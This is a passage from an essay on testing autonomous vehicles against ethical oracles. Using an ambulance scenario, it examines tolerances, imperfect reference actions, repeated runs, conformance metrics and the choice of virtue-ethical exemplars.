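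So far the car had no reason to expect anyone behind the van, but drivers know that a van can hide a pedestrian. If a pedestrian is there with probability q, pulling over has an expected value of −2q under the paper's values and beats blocking whenever q is below 50%. With the utilitarian values in Mousavi's slides (−100 for killing and +10 for giving way) and 0 for blocking, pulling over is better whenever q is below 10% (our arithmetic). Both thresholds are alarmingly high. The values were chosen to compare outcomes known with certainty, and values that look sensible for that purpose can make reckless driving score best when outcomes are uncertain.

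A careful driver would do neither and edge out until they could see past the van. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, by Stenseke (2023), describes a standard model of decisions under partial information in which such an action earns credit for what the agent learns from it. If the tester judges by what is actually on the street, edging out can never be the reference action, because someone who already knows all the facts has nothing to learn. The careful driver then scores below the ideal whether or not anyone is behind the van.

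### How hard the ideal is to compute

Stenseke asks how the number of steps a computer needs to find the best action grows with the number of actions, n. If the computer can look up the value of each single action, it needs roughly n steps. Finding the best plan of several actions is harder, because the value of two actions together may differ from the sum of their separate values. There are 2ⁿ − 1 ways to combine n actions, and the number grows even faster if their order matters. Four actions give 15 combinations, or 64 ordered plans.

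Ten actions, each used at most once, give 1,023 combinations and 9,864,100 ordered plans (our arithmetic). Each simulation of Apollo took Cheng and colleagues about 67 seconds, so simulating all the ordered plans one after another would take about 21 years. A real car can also repeat actions. If it can go left, right or straight on at each of 20 steps, there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences.

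This mainly affects the utilitarian template, which evaluates whole sequences. The deontological template evaluates one action, so the search is short once every action has a value. Stenseke finds that the difficulty in rule-based ethics comes from problems such as applying general rules, reasoning in formal logic and interpreting moral terms. In virtue ethics, it comes from learning.

Anyone adding up consequences must also predict them first. One common tool is the Bayesian network, a diagram of events and the probabilities that connect them. Calculating or even approximating probabilities in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, which means computer scientists don't expect any algorithm to do it efficiently in every case. Planning under partial information is harder still, and if the plan has no time limit the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. Stenseke concludes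 that perfect moral machines are impossible.

These are mostly worst-case results, and Stenseke grants that small or conveniently structured problems may be easy. Unlike the car, a tester can also let a computer search overnight and knows what the simulator contains. Knowing the simulator's contents makes the objective reference easier to find than the subjective one, because the tester doesn't have to work out what the car should have inferred from its percepts. But that is a poor reason to use the objective reference if the test is meant to evaluate decisions.

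### Search and surrogates

Mousavi names three remedies in the slides: search-based testing to find good test inputs, surrogate models to find the ideal action, and domain knowledge to set the tolerance.

Search-based testing chooses scenarios by optimisation. The tester starts with a few scenarios, scores each by the size of the car's shortfall, slightly changes the highest-scoring ones and repeats. After many rounds, the search may find a street where the car behaves badly that random scenarios might never have included.

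A surrogate model is a fast approximation of a slow calculation. The tester simulates perhaps a few hundred manoeuvres in full, trains a statistical model to predict their values, and uses it to estimate the values of thousands more. The training also takes time. Cheng and colleagues compared their own tool with one that used a surrogate, though to choose scenarios rather than to value manoeuvres. That tool took 32 seconds per scenario to guide the search, mostly because of the training, while theirs took less than one.

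Combining the two methods can wrongly fail a car. The search looks for scenarios with a large estimated shortfall, and the estimate is large when the car has driven badly or when the surrogate has overestimated the alternative. A long search will therefore find the scenarios where the surrogate is most wrong as well as those where the car drives worst. Before failing a car, the tester should run the supposedly better action in the full simulator, which takes about a minute at Apollo's speed.

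### Unnecessary detours

Cheng and colleagues tested for poor decisions without computing the best one. They started from scenarios in which they had checked by hand that Apollo took the best path. Their program then added, removed or replaced vehicles and traffic cones, keeping new ones out of the road space that the car needed in each two-second interval. The original path should therefore still be the best, so a car that took a different one had made a worse decision.

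Two runs never follow exactly the same line, so the researchers divided the map into two-metre squares and listed the squares each path touched. The car failed if the squares common to both paths made up 60% or less of all the squares touched by either. For two paths of equal length, the new one must share more than three quarters of its squares with the old one to pass (our arithmetic). The researchers discarded runs in which the car crashed or didn't reach its destination, because other tools already detect those failures.

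The evaluation used six driving tasks, such as a left turn and a U-turn, with four hours for each run and ten repetitions of each experiment. On average, the tool flagged 63.9 scenarios across the six tasks. The best alternative, which made the same kind of harmless change at random, flagged 35.4. Replaying the original path showed that the car could still complete it in 97.9% of the changed scenarios.

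The researchers then reviewed the flagged scenarios and counted only those in which they all agreed that the new path was worse, which left 38.7, or 61%. They confirmed all nine lane-following cases, but only 1.1 of 5.8 in another task. So even in a test of efficient driving, with no ethical dispute, about four in ten failures didn't convince every researcher. The researchers had also written the tool, and outsiders might have confirmed fewer.

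In one case, two obstacles stood near the exit of a junction without blocking it. The lane was 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.1 metres, but the software treated the lane as impassable and took a worse path from the lane beside it. Misjudging the effect of obstacles accounted for 29% of the flagged scenarios, and misjudging the space between them for another 28%.

A tester could apply the method to the ambulance example by starting from a run in which the car makes way correctly and then adding a few cones that leave the free space open. If the car now blocks the ambulance, the tester can tell that something is wrong without computing an ideal action. But the comparison of squares ignores time, so a car that makes way along the same path 20 seconds late still passes. The method also can't test the hard versions of the example, in which a pedestrian is in the free space, because adding a pedestrian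 there isn't a harmless change.

### What an imperfect reference proves

For those versions the tester has to search for a good action and accept that the search may miss the best one. Suppose it finds a feasible action, ref, whose value is within δ of the best feasible action. The car's true shortfall is then the sum of two parts:

Obj(best) − Obj(a) = [Obj(best) − Obj(ref)] + [Obj(ref) − Obj(a)]

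The first bracket lies between 0 and δ, and the second is the shortfall the oracle measures. If the car fails, the measured shortfall is above ε, so the true shortfall is too. If the car passes, the true shortfall is at most ε + δ.

Suppose a lane is free, but the search misses it and finds only the option of scraping another car. The reference then has the value −0.5, δ is 0.5, and a car that scrapes the other one passes the test with a measured shortfall of 0. Its true shortfall is 0.5, which is above the tolerance ε of 0.4 but within the limit of 0.9 that a pass guarantees.

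A fail therefore rests on better evidence than a pass. After a fail, the tester can show the company the better action, and the company can replay it. A pass means only that the search found no action much better than the one the vehicle took, and the search may have stopped too early.

A surrogate removes this advantage if it can overestimate the best value. Suppose it predicts that the car will fit through a gap undamaged, when the car would actually scrape and has no better option. A car that scrapes has then done the best it can, but its measured shortfall is 0.5, so it fails at a tolerance of 0.4. If the surrogate can overestimate the best value by up to η, a fail proves only that the true shortfall is above ε − η.

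A cautious tester can pass the car if the measured shortfall is at most ε − δ, fail it if the shortfall is above ε + η, and treat anything in between as inconclusive. This rule requires the tester to know δ and η, and usually they don't. Some approximation algorithms have a proven limit on their error, but Stenseke points out that the limit can be large and that many real problems have no structure for such an algorithm to exploit. In other cases, the tester can estimate δ, without a guarantee, by running a much longer search on a sample of scenarios and measuring how much the reference improves.

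### Beating the reference

The car sometimes finds a better action than the search did. The subtraction that Akintunde and colleagues use passes that action, but the absolute difference in Mousavi's slides can fail it. In the example above, a car that takes the free lane scores 0.5 better than the reference, so it fails the absolute-difference test at a tolerance of 0.4. The car can beat a feasible reference by at most δ, so the absolute difference can fail a better action only when δ is larger than ε, which means the tester's search was poor.

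A negative shortfall proves that the reference was not the best action, and its size is a minimum value for δ in that scenario. The tester should record the shortfall, adopt the car's action as the new reference and judge earlier runs of the scenario again.

The absolute difference makes more sense when the reference is a pattern to match, as with an exemplar, than when it is a maximum. *Decictor* compares paths in this way and has the same weakness. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the car may choose another route that people would also consider optimal, which is one reason they reviewed the flagged scenarios by hand.

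### The scale of ε

In the tight-space version of the ambulance example, a car that blocks the ambulance falls short by 0.5 and passes if ε is 0.6. If the tester multiplies every value by 10, so that damaging a car counts as −5 and blocking as −10, the rankings stay the same. But the shortfall becomes 5, and the car fails unless ε also rises to 6. Adding the same number to every value doesn't change the verdict, because that number cancels in the subtraction.

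If reviewers have only ranked the actions, any numbers in the right order represent their view equally well. From best to worst, they could score three actions 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 2 and 1. The second action falls short of the best by 1 in the first version and by 98 in the second, so ε has no meaning, and the tester can check only whether some other action ranks higher.

Expressing the shortfall as a share of the distance between the best and worst options would avoid the problem of scale, but the verdict would then depend on which very bad options the tester happened to list. In the tight space, if the worst option is hitting one pedestrian, the values run from −0.5 to −2, and blocking the ambulance loses a third of that distance. If the tester adds the option of driving into a bus queue and hitting ten people, for −20, blocking loses less than 3% (our arithmetic), and a car that blocks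 the ambulance would pass under almost any tolerance.

The tolerance is better tied to a harm that people can picture. Under the paper's values, "less than one damaged car" means less than 0.5, and the phrase still applies if somebody rescales the values. This is probably the most useful form for Mousavi's "domain knowledge", since a residents' association can discuss whether to overlook a scratched bumper but cannot discuss a figure like 0.4. The tester also needs to know how much scores vary between simulator runs. If the same manoeuvre scores anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1 (illustrative figures), a tolerance of 0.05 will fail cars at random.

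### Good enough

If the theory requires the best action, any ε above 0 changes the theory unless ε covers only measurement error. An agent satisfices when it accepts a good enough option instead of looking for the best. Hurka (2014), in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, distinguishes absolute-level satisficing, which accepts any outcome above a fixed threshold, from comparative satisficing, which accepts any outcome reasonably close to the best available. The ε rule is comparative, so it can pass a car even when every option is terrible.

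The philosopher Michael Slote defended satisficing in 1984. In one of his examples, a hotel manager offers a free cabin to a poor family whose car has broken down. She picks the first one on her list that is in good repair and large enough, without checking whether a later one is nicer. A strict utilitarian has to say she could have done more good. Slote thought she had acted well, and most people would agree.

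In 2006 Ben Bradley objected that satisficing theories permit people to make things worse for no reason, as long as the result is still good enough. Suppose that a lane was free, but the car made way for the ambulance by scraping another car instead. With ε at 0.5, the scrape passes. A lower tolerance would rule it out, but some smaller harm, such as breaking a wing mirror, would still pass.

The hotel manager saves herself some trouble by stopping early, but the car spares nobody any trouble by scraping its neighbour. Some defenders of satisficing allow less than the best only where doing the best would be too great a burden on the agent. A car has no time off or savings to give up, so this condition hardly applies to it. Braking hard to reach the ideal can hurt its passengers, but a utilitarian sum already includes that harm. Moral leniency is therefore a weak reason for ε in vehicles,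 though ε can still be justified as a margin of error.

A second check would deal with Bradley's objection. Besides applying ε, the tester can use Pareto dominance and fail any action if a feasible alternative was better for somebody affected and worse for nobody, by more than the measurement error. Taking the free lane was better for the owner of the scraped car and, if it cleared the way just as fast, no worse for the patient. So the scrape fails whatever ε is. A car that blocks the ambulance to avoid scraping its neighbour passes this check, because the neighbour's owner benefits, so the tester still needs ε to judge that case.

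A consequentialist could also give up the pass mark. Norcross (2006) argues that consequentialists should evaluate actions purely by degree, because the amount of good an action produces is a matter of degree. On this view the tester should report that the car fell short by 0.5, without a pass or fail verdict. A regulator still has to decide whether the car may go on the road, but it can use the reported shortfalls to do so. Norcross does not extend the argument to deontology, where one would not expect wrongness to come in degrees.

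### Repeated runs

Autonomous systems vary between runs, so the tester needs a second threshold, the share of runs that must pass. A count of verdicts does not show how large each shortfall was, so the tester can set a separate pass rate for each duty, much stricter for the duty to avoid hitting people than for the duty to avoid scraping cars.

No finite number of runs can prove that a car never fails. If it fails with probability q in each run, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the clean record leaves plausible, at the usual 95% level of confidence:

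(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from ln(0.05), which is about −3.0, and the approximation works because ln(1 − q) is close to −q when q is small. After 100 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. To bring that limit down to one in a thousand, the tester needs about 3,000 clean runs, or 56 hours of simulation at Apollo's 67 seconds per run.

A few failures raise the limit considerably. If a car makes way in 97 of 100 runs, its observed failure rate is 3%, but the 95% upper limit is 7.6%. If the required pass rate is 95%, the car seems to meet it, but the test hasn't shown that it does. To show this, the tester could require 59 runs without a failure, 93 with at most one, or 153 with at most three (our arithmetic), and should choose before starting. A car with a true failure rate of 5% has about a one-in-twenty chance of passing such a test. If the company may retake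 it 14 times, the car has about an even chance of passing at least once.

If the reference is imperfect, a pass guarantees only that the shortfall is at most ε + δ. The 3/n limit therefore applies to the rate of shortfalls above ε + δ, and smaller ones may be more common.

The runs must also be independent and drawn from the situations the tester cares about. If the software and the simulator start every run from the same random seed, all 3,000 runs may be identical. Scenarios that a search selected because the car does badly in them can't be used to estimate how often it fails in ordinary traffic. The tester needs them to find faults, but needs a separate random sample to measure the failure rate.

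## The virtue-ethical oracle: comparison with an exemplary agent

Under virtue ethics, the tester compares the vehicle's decision with an exemplar's, rather than adding up values or searching for a best action. The tester has to decide who the exemplar is and what counts as a resemblance.

### Zagzebski's exemplars

*Exemplarist Virtue Theory* (Linda Zagzebski, 2010) applies a theory of reference developed by Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam to moral words. People used the word "gold" correctly for thousands of years before anyone knew its atomic structure, because they could point to a sample and use the word for whatever was the same element. Zagzebski proposes that people can likewise talk about a good person without first defining goodness, by pointing to somebody they admire, such as Francis of Assisi or Confucius, and meaning a person like that.

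People pick out exemplars through admiration. Zagzebski trusts this emotion when it survives reflection and other people's criticism, much as we trust our eyesight, but she accepts that a whole community could admire the wrong people. She then defines the other moral terms through the exemplars:

- a virtue is a trait we admire in an admirable person
- a right act in some circumstances is the one the admirable person would take the balance of reasons to favour most
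- a duty is an act the admirable person would feel guilty for not doing
- a good state of affairs is one at which admirable people aim

Her definition of a right act concerns what the exemplar would judge best, but a recording of the exemplar's driving contains only what they did. Even an excellent driver is sometimes slow to notice a siren. A tester could review each recorded drive with the exemplar and discard any that the exemplar regrets.

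Zagzebski also warns that a moral theory is not a manual. She compares it to a map of the world and says that someone who only wants to get from one place to another would do better with a satellite navigation system. Her theory does not offer the verdict on every run that a tester may need.

### The two-way test

In the 2023 template, the exemplar is a set S of pairs, each containing a percept sequence and the sequence of actions the exemplar takes in response. The tester gives the car a set of percept sequences and records its behaviour as a set B of such pairs. The car passes if every pair in each set is within ε of some pair in the other.

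Akintunde and colleagues state both directions in their text, but the formula in their summary table runs from B to S twice, so its second half only repeats the first. The corrected form is

∀b ∈ B ∃s ∈ S: dist(b, s) ≤ ε, and ∀s ∈ S ∃b ∈ B: dist(s, b) ≤ ε

The first half requires that each of the car's actions be similar to one of the exemplar's, and the second requires that each of the exemplar's actions be similar to one of the car's.

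Even the corrected formula needs two restrictions. The paper bases the distance on how similar the actions are. If the distance ignores the percepts, a car that holds its lane beside a free space matches an exemplar who held the lane because a pedestrian was in the way. The tester should therefore compare only responses to the same percept sequence p. S should also contain only the percept sequences that the tester used. Otherwise every car fails a test without a level crossing, because nothing in B matches what the exemplar does at level crossings.

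The choice of distance also affects the verdict. The paper suggests one akin to the objective function of the deontological template. If dist is the difference between two values of Obj, the exemplar supplies only a reference action, and the list of duties determines how far the vehicle's action is from it. A distance in seconds or metres keeps the virtue-ethical oracle separate from the deontological one.

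Suppose an ambulance approaches, there is free space at the roadside, and the exemplar pulls over either immediately or after 2 seconds. The tolerance ε is 0.5 seconds. A car that always takes 2.5 seconds passes the formula as printed, because its response is within 0.5 seconds of the exemplar's slower one. But the car has no response that close to the exemplar's immediate one, so it fails the two-way test. The table adds other cars and the stricter all-pairs condition from Mousavi's slides, which requires every response of the car to be close to every response of the exemplar. All figures are illustrative.

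| The car pulls over after | Car's behaviour has a counterpart | Exemplar's behaviour has a counterpart | Two-way test | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 2.5 seconds | yes | no | fail | fail |
| always 0 seconds | yes | no | fail | fail |
| 0 or 2 seconds | yes | yes | pass | fail |
| 0, 2 or 30 seconds | no | yes | fail | fail |

### Is one direction enough?

The second row of the table is a strong argument for dropping the second direction. A car that always makes way at once fails because it is never two seconds late. But a driver who does only what an exemplar might do seems to have done nothing wrong, even if their range of actions is narrow.

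Engineers also use a one-way comparison when a model allows several responses to one input. In *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014) call this behavioural inclusion, which means that the simpler model can produce every response the more detailed system gives to the same input.

The one-way test can miss a defect of character, which is what virtue ethics evaluates. Suppose that in ten identical runs the exemplar lets a driver merge from a side road nine times, and the car under test never does. The car passes because each of its runs matches the one in which the exemplar didn't let the driver in, yet most people would call it a selfish driver. The second direction, which checks that each of the exemplar's responses has a counterpart among the car's, catches this car. But if the car lets a single driver in during a thousand runs,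 it passes, because a set doesn't record how often anything happens.

A tester can compare frequencies instead. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) mentions earlier work that measures the difference between two random systems by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average shift that would turn one system's outcomes into the other's. If the exemplar pulls over at once half the time and after 2 seconds the other half, a car that always takes 2.5 seconds is 1.5 seconds away (our arithmetic). A car that always pulls over at once is 1 second away, so the measure still penalizes it for sometimes being faster than the exemplar.

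Before using the second direction, the tester should find out why the exemplar's responses vary. For example, the exemplar may have waited 2 seconds because a cyclist was alongside. The two responses then belong to different percept sequences, and the exemplar has only one response for the empty road. A car that takes 2.5 seconds on the empty road now correctly fails in the first direction as well. If the exemplar's responses vary for no reason, the car need not reproduce the variation. I would use the first direction for the verdict on each run and apply the second only to behaviour that reviewers have identified as a mark of good character, such as letting people merge.

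### Why nobody may pass the all-pairs test

Mousavi's slides require every behaviour of the agent to be within ε of every behaviour of the exemplar under the same input. If two exemplary responses to the same input, s₁ and s₂, are more than 2ε apart, no agent can meet this condition. Suppose some response b did. It would lie within ε of both, and by the triangle inequality

dist(s₁, s₂) ≤ dist(s₁, b) + dist(b, s₂) ≤ ε + ε = 2ε

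This contradicts the assumption, so b does not exist. In the ambulance case, the exemplar's two responses are 2 seconds apart and 2ε is 1 second, so every car fails, whatever it does.

The exemplar itself fails at a smaller distance than that, because the test then compares s₁ with s₂ and fails it if they are more than ε apart. When the two responses are between ε and 2ε apart, only a compromise between them can pass, and that compromise can be dangerous. Suppose the exemplar steers either 1 metre to the left or 1 metre to the right of an obstacle, and ε is 1 metre. The only path within 1 metre of both runs into the obstacle.

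If the exemplar and the car each have exactly one response to every input, all versions of the test agree, so the all-pairs condition is harmless. The tester needs one of the other versions when the exemplar can choose among several good responses.

### Measuring the distance between movements

Response times leave out most of what a car does while pulling over. To compare whole movements, a tester can use methods from conformance testing, which checks that a finished system behaves like its model. Engineers use it for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls something physical, such as an engine.

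Abbas and colleagues start both systems in the same condition, give them the same input and search for an input that makes their outputs differ significantly. They allow a tolerance τ in time and a tolerance ε in value. Leaving out some detail, two movements y and y′ are close if

for every time t there is a time t′ with |t − t′| ≤ τ and ‖y(t) − y′(t′)‖ ≤ ε

and the same holds with y and y′ exchanged. The full definition also covers sudden switches, for example from cruising to yielding, and compares only moments before and after which each system has switched the same number of times.

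Two tolerances are better than one because a small delay can produce a large gap. Suppose two cars start from rest, follow the same path and stop at the same place, but the second starts half a second later. When both are travelling at 10 metres per second, they are 5 metres apart. A tester who has only ε must set it to 5 metres to pass the second car, and would then also pass a car that drives 5 metres to the side, on the pavement. If τ is 0.5 seconds and ε is 0.2 metres, for example, the late car passes and the car on the pavement fails.

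Because t′ may be earlier than t at one moment and later at the next, a car could do two things in the wrong order and still be within the tolerance. The Skorokhod metric, which *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* describes as a stronger notion, rules this out by stretching or compressing time while keeping events in order.

Abbas and colleagues note that they don't use "distance" in the mathematical sense, but the argument against the all-pairs test still works for their measure. If a car's movement is close to each of two exemplary movements, applying the definition twice shows that those two are close to each other with both tolerances doubled. If two exemplary movements are further apart than that, no car can pass the test.

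In *Notions of Conformance Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Khakpour and Mousavi (2015) compare this measure with two others. They point out that the model behind this measure is a function, which returns one output for each input. The model therefore cannot represent an exemplar who sometimes pulls left and sometimes right on the same street. The models behind the other two measures allow several outputs for the same input.

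A computer compares samples rather than continuous movements, and this can change the verdict. If the tester records positions once a second, the matching moment may fall between two samples, and a car that conforms can fail. Mohaqeqi and Mousavi (2016), in *Sound Test-Suites for Cyber-Physical Systems*, prove error bounds that prevent unsound verdicts for a given model and sampling rate.

Physical closeness can also be the wrong thing to measure. If the exemplar pulls right and the car pulls left, they end up several metres apart, even though both let the ambulance through equally fast. Abbas and colleagues accept that their measure is stricter than those designed for one application. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* defines conformance relative to a task, so two systems can conform while following completely different paths. In the ambulance case, a tester could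 compare how long each driver delays the ambulance and how close each comes to other people.

One of Abbas and colleagues' reasons for testing conformance also supports using exemplars rather than lists of duties. They argue that engineers shouldn't just check the finished system against its specification, because much of a complex system's behaviour is never specified. If the system behaves like a trusted model, its unspecified behaviour will probably resemble the model's too. An exemplar likewise covers situations for which nobody has written a rule, but confidence in the car then depends entirely on confidence in the exemplar.

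### Getting closer to the exemplar

Akintunde and colleagues' second oracle measures convergence, or how much more closely long traces match the exemplar than short ones do. They give no formula, and the work they cite for the measure is about failures in how a car's features interact. One could define D(n) as the average distance from the exemplar over the first n hours of a trace, and pass the car if D(n) falls as n grows.

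Suppose a car gives way to ambulances 60 seconds later than the exemplar in the first hour, 50 seconds later in the second and 45 in the third, with the excess over 40 seconds continuing to halve every hour. D(n) starts at 60, drops to 55 and then 51.7, and keeps falling (our arithmetic). The car satisfies the convergence oracle for as long as the test runs, but it never gets within 40 seconds of the exemplar. A car that matches the exemplar from the first minute fails because its D(n) is always 0 and can't fall.

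Requiring the distance D(n) to approach 0 would exclude the slow learner in theory, but no test can confirm that the requirement is met, because every test ends after finitely many hours and a finite trace does not determine whether D(n) approaches 0.

The average can also fall when the car has learned nothing. If it blocks an ambulance for 60 seconds in the first hour and then drives nine hours on an empty motorway, D(10) is 6. To measure learning, the tester has to run the same scenarios at the beginning and the end, and should require the later distance to be within ε. The improvement is then extra information about a car that has passed, and perhaps a reason to retest one that has narrowly failed.

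### Learning honesty from a seller

In *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018) turned Zagzebski's theory into a formal logic. They wanted to build virtuous machines, but a tester could also use their definitions to decide who the exemplar is and which traits to look for.

In their logic, agent a admires an action of agent b if a is pleased and believes that b is somebody else, that b performed the action earlier and that the action's total utility is positive. Agent e becomes an exemplar for a learner once the learner has admired e's actions n times. The learner then looks for e's traits. A trait is a pair ⟨σ, α⟩ of a type of situation and a type of action, and e has it if e performed α in at least m situations that σ generalises.

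To generalise, the program replaces whatever differs between the situations with a variable. From "honest when talking with Jack" and "honest when talking with Jill" it derives "honest when talking with x", for any x. It needs only one or two examples, so it suits moral learning better than methods that need thousands. But x could also be the murderer who asks where your friend is hiding, in the case Ganascia programmed. If an exemplary driver pulls over for an ambulance and for a fire engine, the program could conclude that one should pull over for any vehicle.

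The requirement of m situations also sets no limit on how often the agent may act otherwise. With m at 3, a driver who has given way to three ambulances and blocked three hundred still counts as having the trait of giving way. An earlier version of the work, *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (2018), instead required the action in a large fraction of the situations.

The demonstration is set in a small market. A seller has one new item and one old item and describes both correctly. An observer sees this, knows some of the seller's beliefs and regards the seller as an exemplar. From these facts, a theorem prover derived that the observer acquires a form of honesty, and when asked about another item, the observer answered truthfully. The prover took 3.6 seconds. The demonstration covers only the last part of the theory, because the researchers supplied the seller's status as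 an exemplar as an input instead of having the observer's admiration build up.

The condition of positive utility makes it questionable whether the formalisation is still virtue ethics. For Zagzebski, we identify good people by admiring them, without any prior standard, and a good state of affairs is one that such people aim for. In the formalisation, however, the observer must know which states of affairs are good before admiring anybody. If the utilities come from the exemplars' aims, the definition is circular; otherwise, the exemplars are chosen partly on consequentialist grounds. Govindarajulu and colleagues leave the source of the utilities to future work.

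The positive-utility condition excludes people we admire, even if the action needn't be the best one available and the observer must also be pleased, which would make positive utility necessary but not sufficient. For example, a driver who stops at a crash and tries but fails to save a stranger may have produced no benefit. Dropping the earlier version's requirement that an action have no negative consequences was an improvement, because under it nobody could have admired a driver who scraped their own car to let an ambulance through.

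In the later version, utility is also part of the trait that the observer learns. The earlier trait is to state an item's condition correctly, while the later one is to do so when the observer believes that this has positive utility. A seller with the later trait could keep quiet about a worn brake whenever the disadvantages of honesty seemed to outweigh the benefits, which is not what people admire in an honest seller. The earlier trait is closer to rule utilitarianism, because benefits help to select the habit and the agent then keeps to it.

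The text defines a virtue as a trait that at least n virtuous agents have, but the printed formula omits the condition that the agents be virtuous. Any habit that n drivers share, including tailgating, would count as a virtue under the formula. Even with the condition restored, a harmless quirk shared by n exemplars would count. Zagzebski avoids this by requiring that we admire the trait itself.

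### Motive and practical wisdom

A car can match the exemplar in every run without having any virtue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* describes a virtue as a disposition to notice, feel, choose and act in certain ways for certain reasons. People who deal honestly only because they fear getting caught lack the virtue of honesty. Similarly, a car that gives way only because its maker fears fines doesn't show consideration for the patient.

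Testers can concede this and still use the oracle, because a regulator cares about how the car will behave. As with the deontological oracle, testers could expose some bad motives, but not all, by varying the scenario, for example by removing all cameras and officials from the street.

The objection is harder to answer when it concerns practical wisdom, the ability to recognise what a new situation requires. A car could store the exemplar's response to every percept sequence in the test and still be unable to choose the right action on any other street. The tester can hold some scenarios back, and good results on those are evidence that the car does more than retrieve stored responses. But the tester can compare the car only with responses the exemplar has already given or can be asked for, and these are least likely to cover the unusual situations that most require wisdom.

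### When exemplars disagree

Zagzebski cites research by Lawrence Walker and Karl Hennig that suggests three distinct types of moral exemplar: just, brave and caring. In the tight-space version of the ambulance example, a brave driver might squeeze through and risk a scrape, while a caring one might wait to avoid frightening a frail passenger in the next car.

If S combines the behaviour of both exemplars, the two-way test requires the car to imitate each of them some of the time, and the all-pairs test may be impossible to pass. The one-way test accepts either response, which seems right for a single run. Over many runs, however, the car could follow whichever exemplar suits its owner, such as the brave one when the owner is late and the caring one when a scrape would cost the owner money. It would still pass, because each run would have a counterpart in S, even though neither exemplar drives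 that way.

To prevent this, the tester can keep a separate set Sᵢ for each exemplar i and require that at least one of them matches the car throughout:

∃i ∀b ∈ B ∃s ∈ Sᵢ: dist(b, s) ≤ ε

This fits the idea that virtue belongs to a whole character. It also fails a car that has good reasons for combining the best of each exemplar, so reviewers should examine the failures before anyone acts on them.

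### Situations an exemplar would have avoided

The car in the earlier example ignored the radio message for ten seconds, until it could clear the lane only by hitting a pedestrian. A virtuous driver would have moved over earlier, so S contains no response to this percept sequence. Under the one-way formula, the car therefore fails whatever it does next.

Nieswandt and Hlobil describe the general problem in *Virtues for the Imperfect*. Many virtue ethicists say that an action is right if a fully virtuous agent would characteristically do it in the same circumstances. If merely being in the circumstances shows that an agent isn't fully virtuous, a fully virtuous agent could never be in them, yet some action may still be right.

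A tester with a simulator can fail the car for the ten-second delay, then start a new run from the moment the space has filled up, with the exemplar driving. Whatever the exemplar does becomes the standard for the rest of the original run. If nobody has recorded the exemplar's response to that situation, the verdict should be inconclusive.

Comparing the agent with an exemplar who takes over the wheel doesn't cover duties that arise from the agent's own fault. After a car hits a cyclist, an exemplar who takes over would stop and call for help, as any decent bystander would, but would have nothing to confess and owe no compensation. Zagzebski admits that an ordinary person may have reasons for acting that no exemplar has, and that perhaps no exemplar has ever been in that person's circumstances.

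### Learners who should not copy the virtuous

In 2003 the philosopher Robert Johnson argued that people who want to become better must sometimes do things a virtuous person wouldn't. In one of his examples, a habitual liar tries to become more honest by keeping a list of his lies, which a fully honest person would not need. McAleer (2010), in *Four Solutions to the Alleged Incompleteness of Virtue Ethics*, adds that a temperate person can walk safely past the ice cream in a supermarket, but that he himself had better avoid that aisle.

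A driverless car with weak night vision is in a similar position. It should slow down on a dark road where an excellent human driver would not, but the one-way oracle fails it for this caution. The tester can partly fix this by showing the exemplar only what the car's sensors delivered, because the exemplar will then probably slow down too. This doesn't help with poor judgement, which the exemplar doesn't share. Software that often misjudges gaps should refuse gaps that the exemplar would take on the same sensor data.

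Tiberius, in *How to Think About Virtue and Right*, replied to Johnson in 2006 that an action is right if it accords with the reasons that would guide a virtuous person. Respect for other people can be the reason for both the liar's list and the honest person's plain speaking. McAleer objects that very different actions can share a reason. His example is the television series *Dexter*, in which a serial killer and his police detective sister both want justice and a safer city. If the tester describes reasons broadly, the oracle passes far too many actions, but if the tester describes them narrowly, the learner and the exemplar no longer share them. The trace also doesn't record the car's reasons.

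One of McAleer's own solutions is easier to turn into an oracle. He suggests calling an action wrong if a fully vicious person would characteristically do it. A vicious person wouldn't try to improve, so failing to improve is wrong and the liar ought to keep his list. A tester could collect a set V of examples of vicious driving and fail any car whose driving comes within ε of V. The cautious car on the dark road passes, since vicious drivers don't slow down for other people's safety. But vicious drivers also stop at red lights and stay in their lanes most of the time, so V should contain only the behaviour that makes them vicious, and someone has to decide which behaviour that is.

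The dissertation *Virtue Ethics and Right Action* instead compares each person with a virtuous person at a similar stage of moral development. This fits the convergence oracle, because the tester would compare a new car with a good learner and an experienced one with a master. I find this the weakest of these replies for public roads, because a patient in a blocked ambulance is no better off if the car is doing well for a beginner.

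### Few saints in the driving logs

Akintunde and colleagues suggest learning the behaviour of an idealised driver from driving logs, with accidents as negative examples. Such logs record mostly ordinary driving. Removing the accidents keeps lucky tailgaters in the data and may exclude careful drivers who were hit from behind. A model trained on the remaining data will approximate the typical accident-free driver, whom nobody has identified as exemplary. Regulators have reasons to use a competent human driver as a benchmark, but a virtue-ethical oracle needs a higher standard.

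How serious this is depends on how rare virtue is. Govindarajulu and colleagues quote the philosopher Mark Alfano's list of the core claims of virtue ethics, one being that a "non-negligible cohort of saints" exists. Curzer (2023) takes a less demanding view, observing that most of us regard ourselves and others as virtuous in most respects, though not perfectly so. A person may handle money and anger badly and still be courageous and temperate.

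On that view, a tester doesn't need a driver who is exemplary in every respect. They could ask paramedics which drivers make way well and cyclists which drivers overtake well, then record the drivers each group chooses performing only that manoeuvre. This would restore the role of admiration, which searching the logs leaves out. But the resulting S combines several people's best habits, so the tester can't require the car to match one person's whole character and has to decide whose habit applies when an ambulance and a cyclist are both present.

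People can also admire the wrong person. According to the Gifford Archives, Zagzebski's main examples in her later work are Confucius, Leopold Socha and Jean Vanier, who founded the L'Arche communities for people with intellectual disabilities. In 2020, after Vanier's death, an inquiry for L'Arche found that he had abused at least six women. Zagzebski's theory allows people to correct such mistakes, just as they can discover that a sample they took for gold is something else. A tester should therefore record which exemplar each member of S came from and keep the cars' traces. The tester can then remove a discredited exemplar and recompute the verdicts without repeating the runs.

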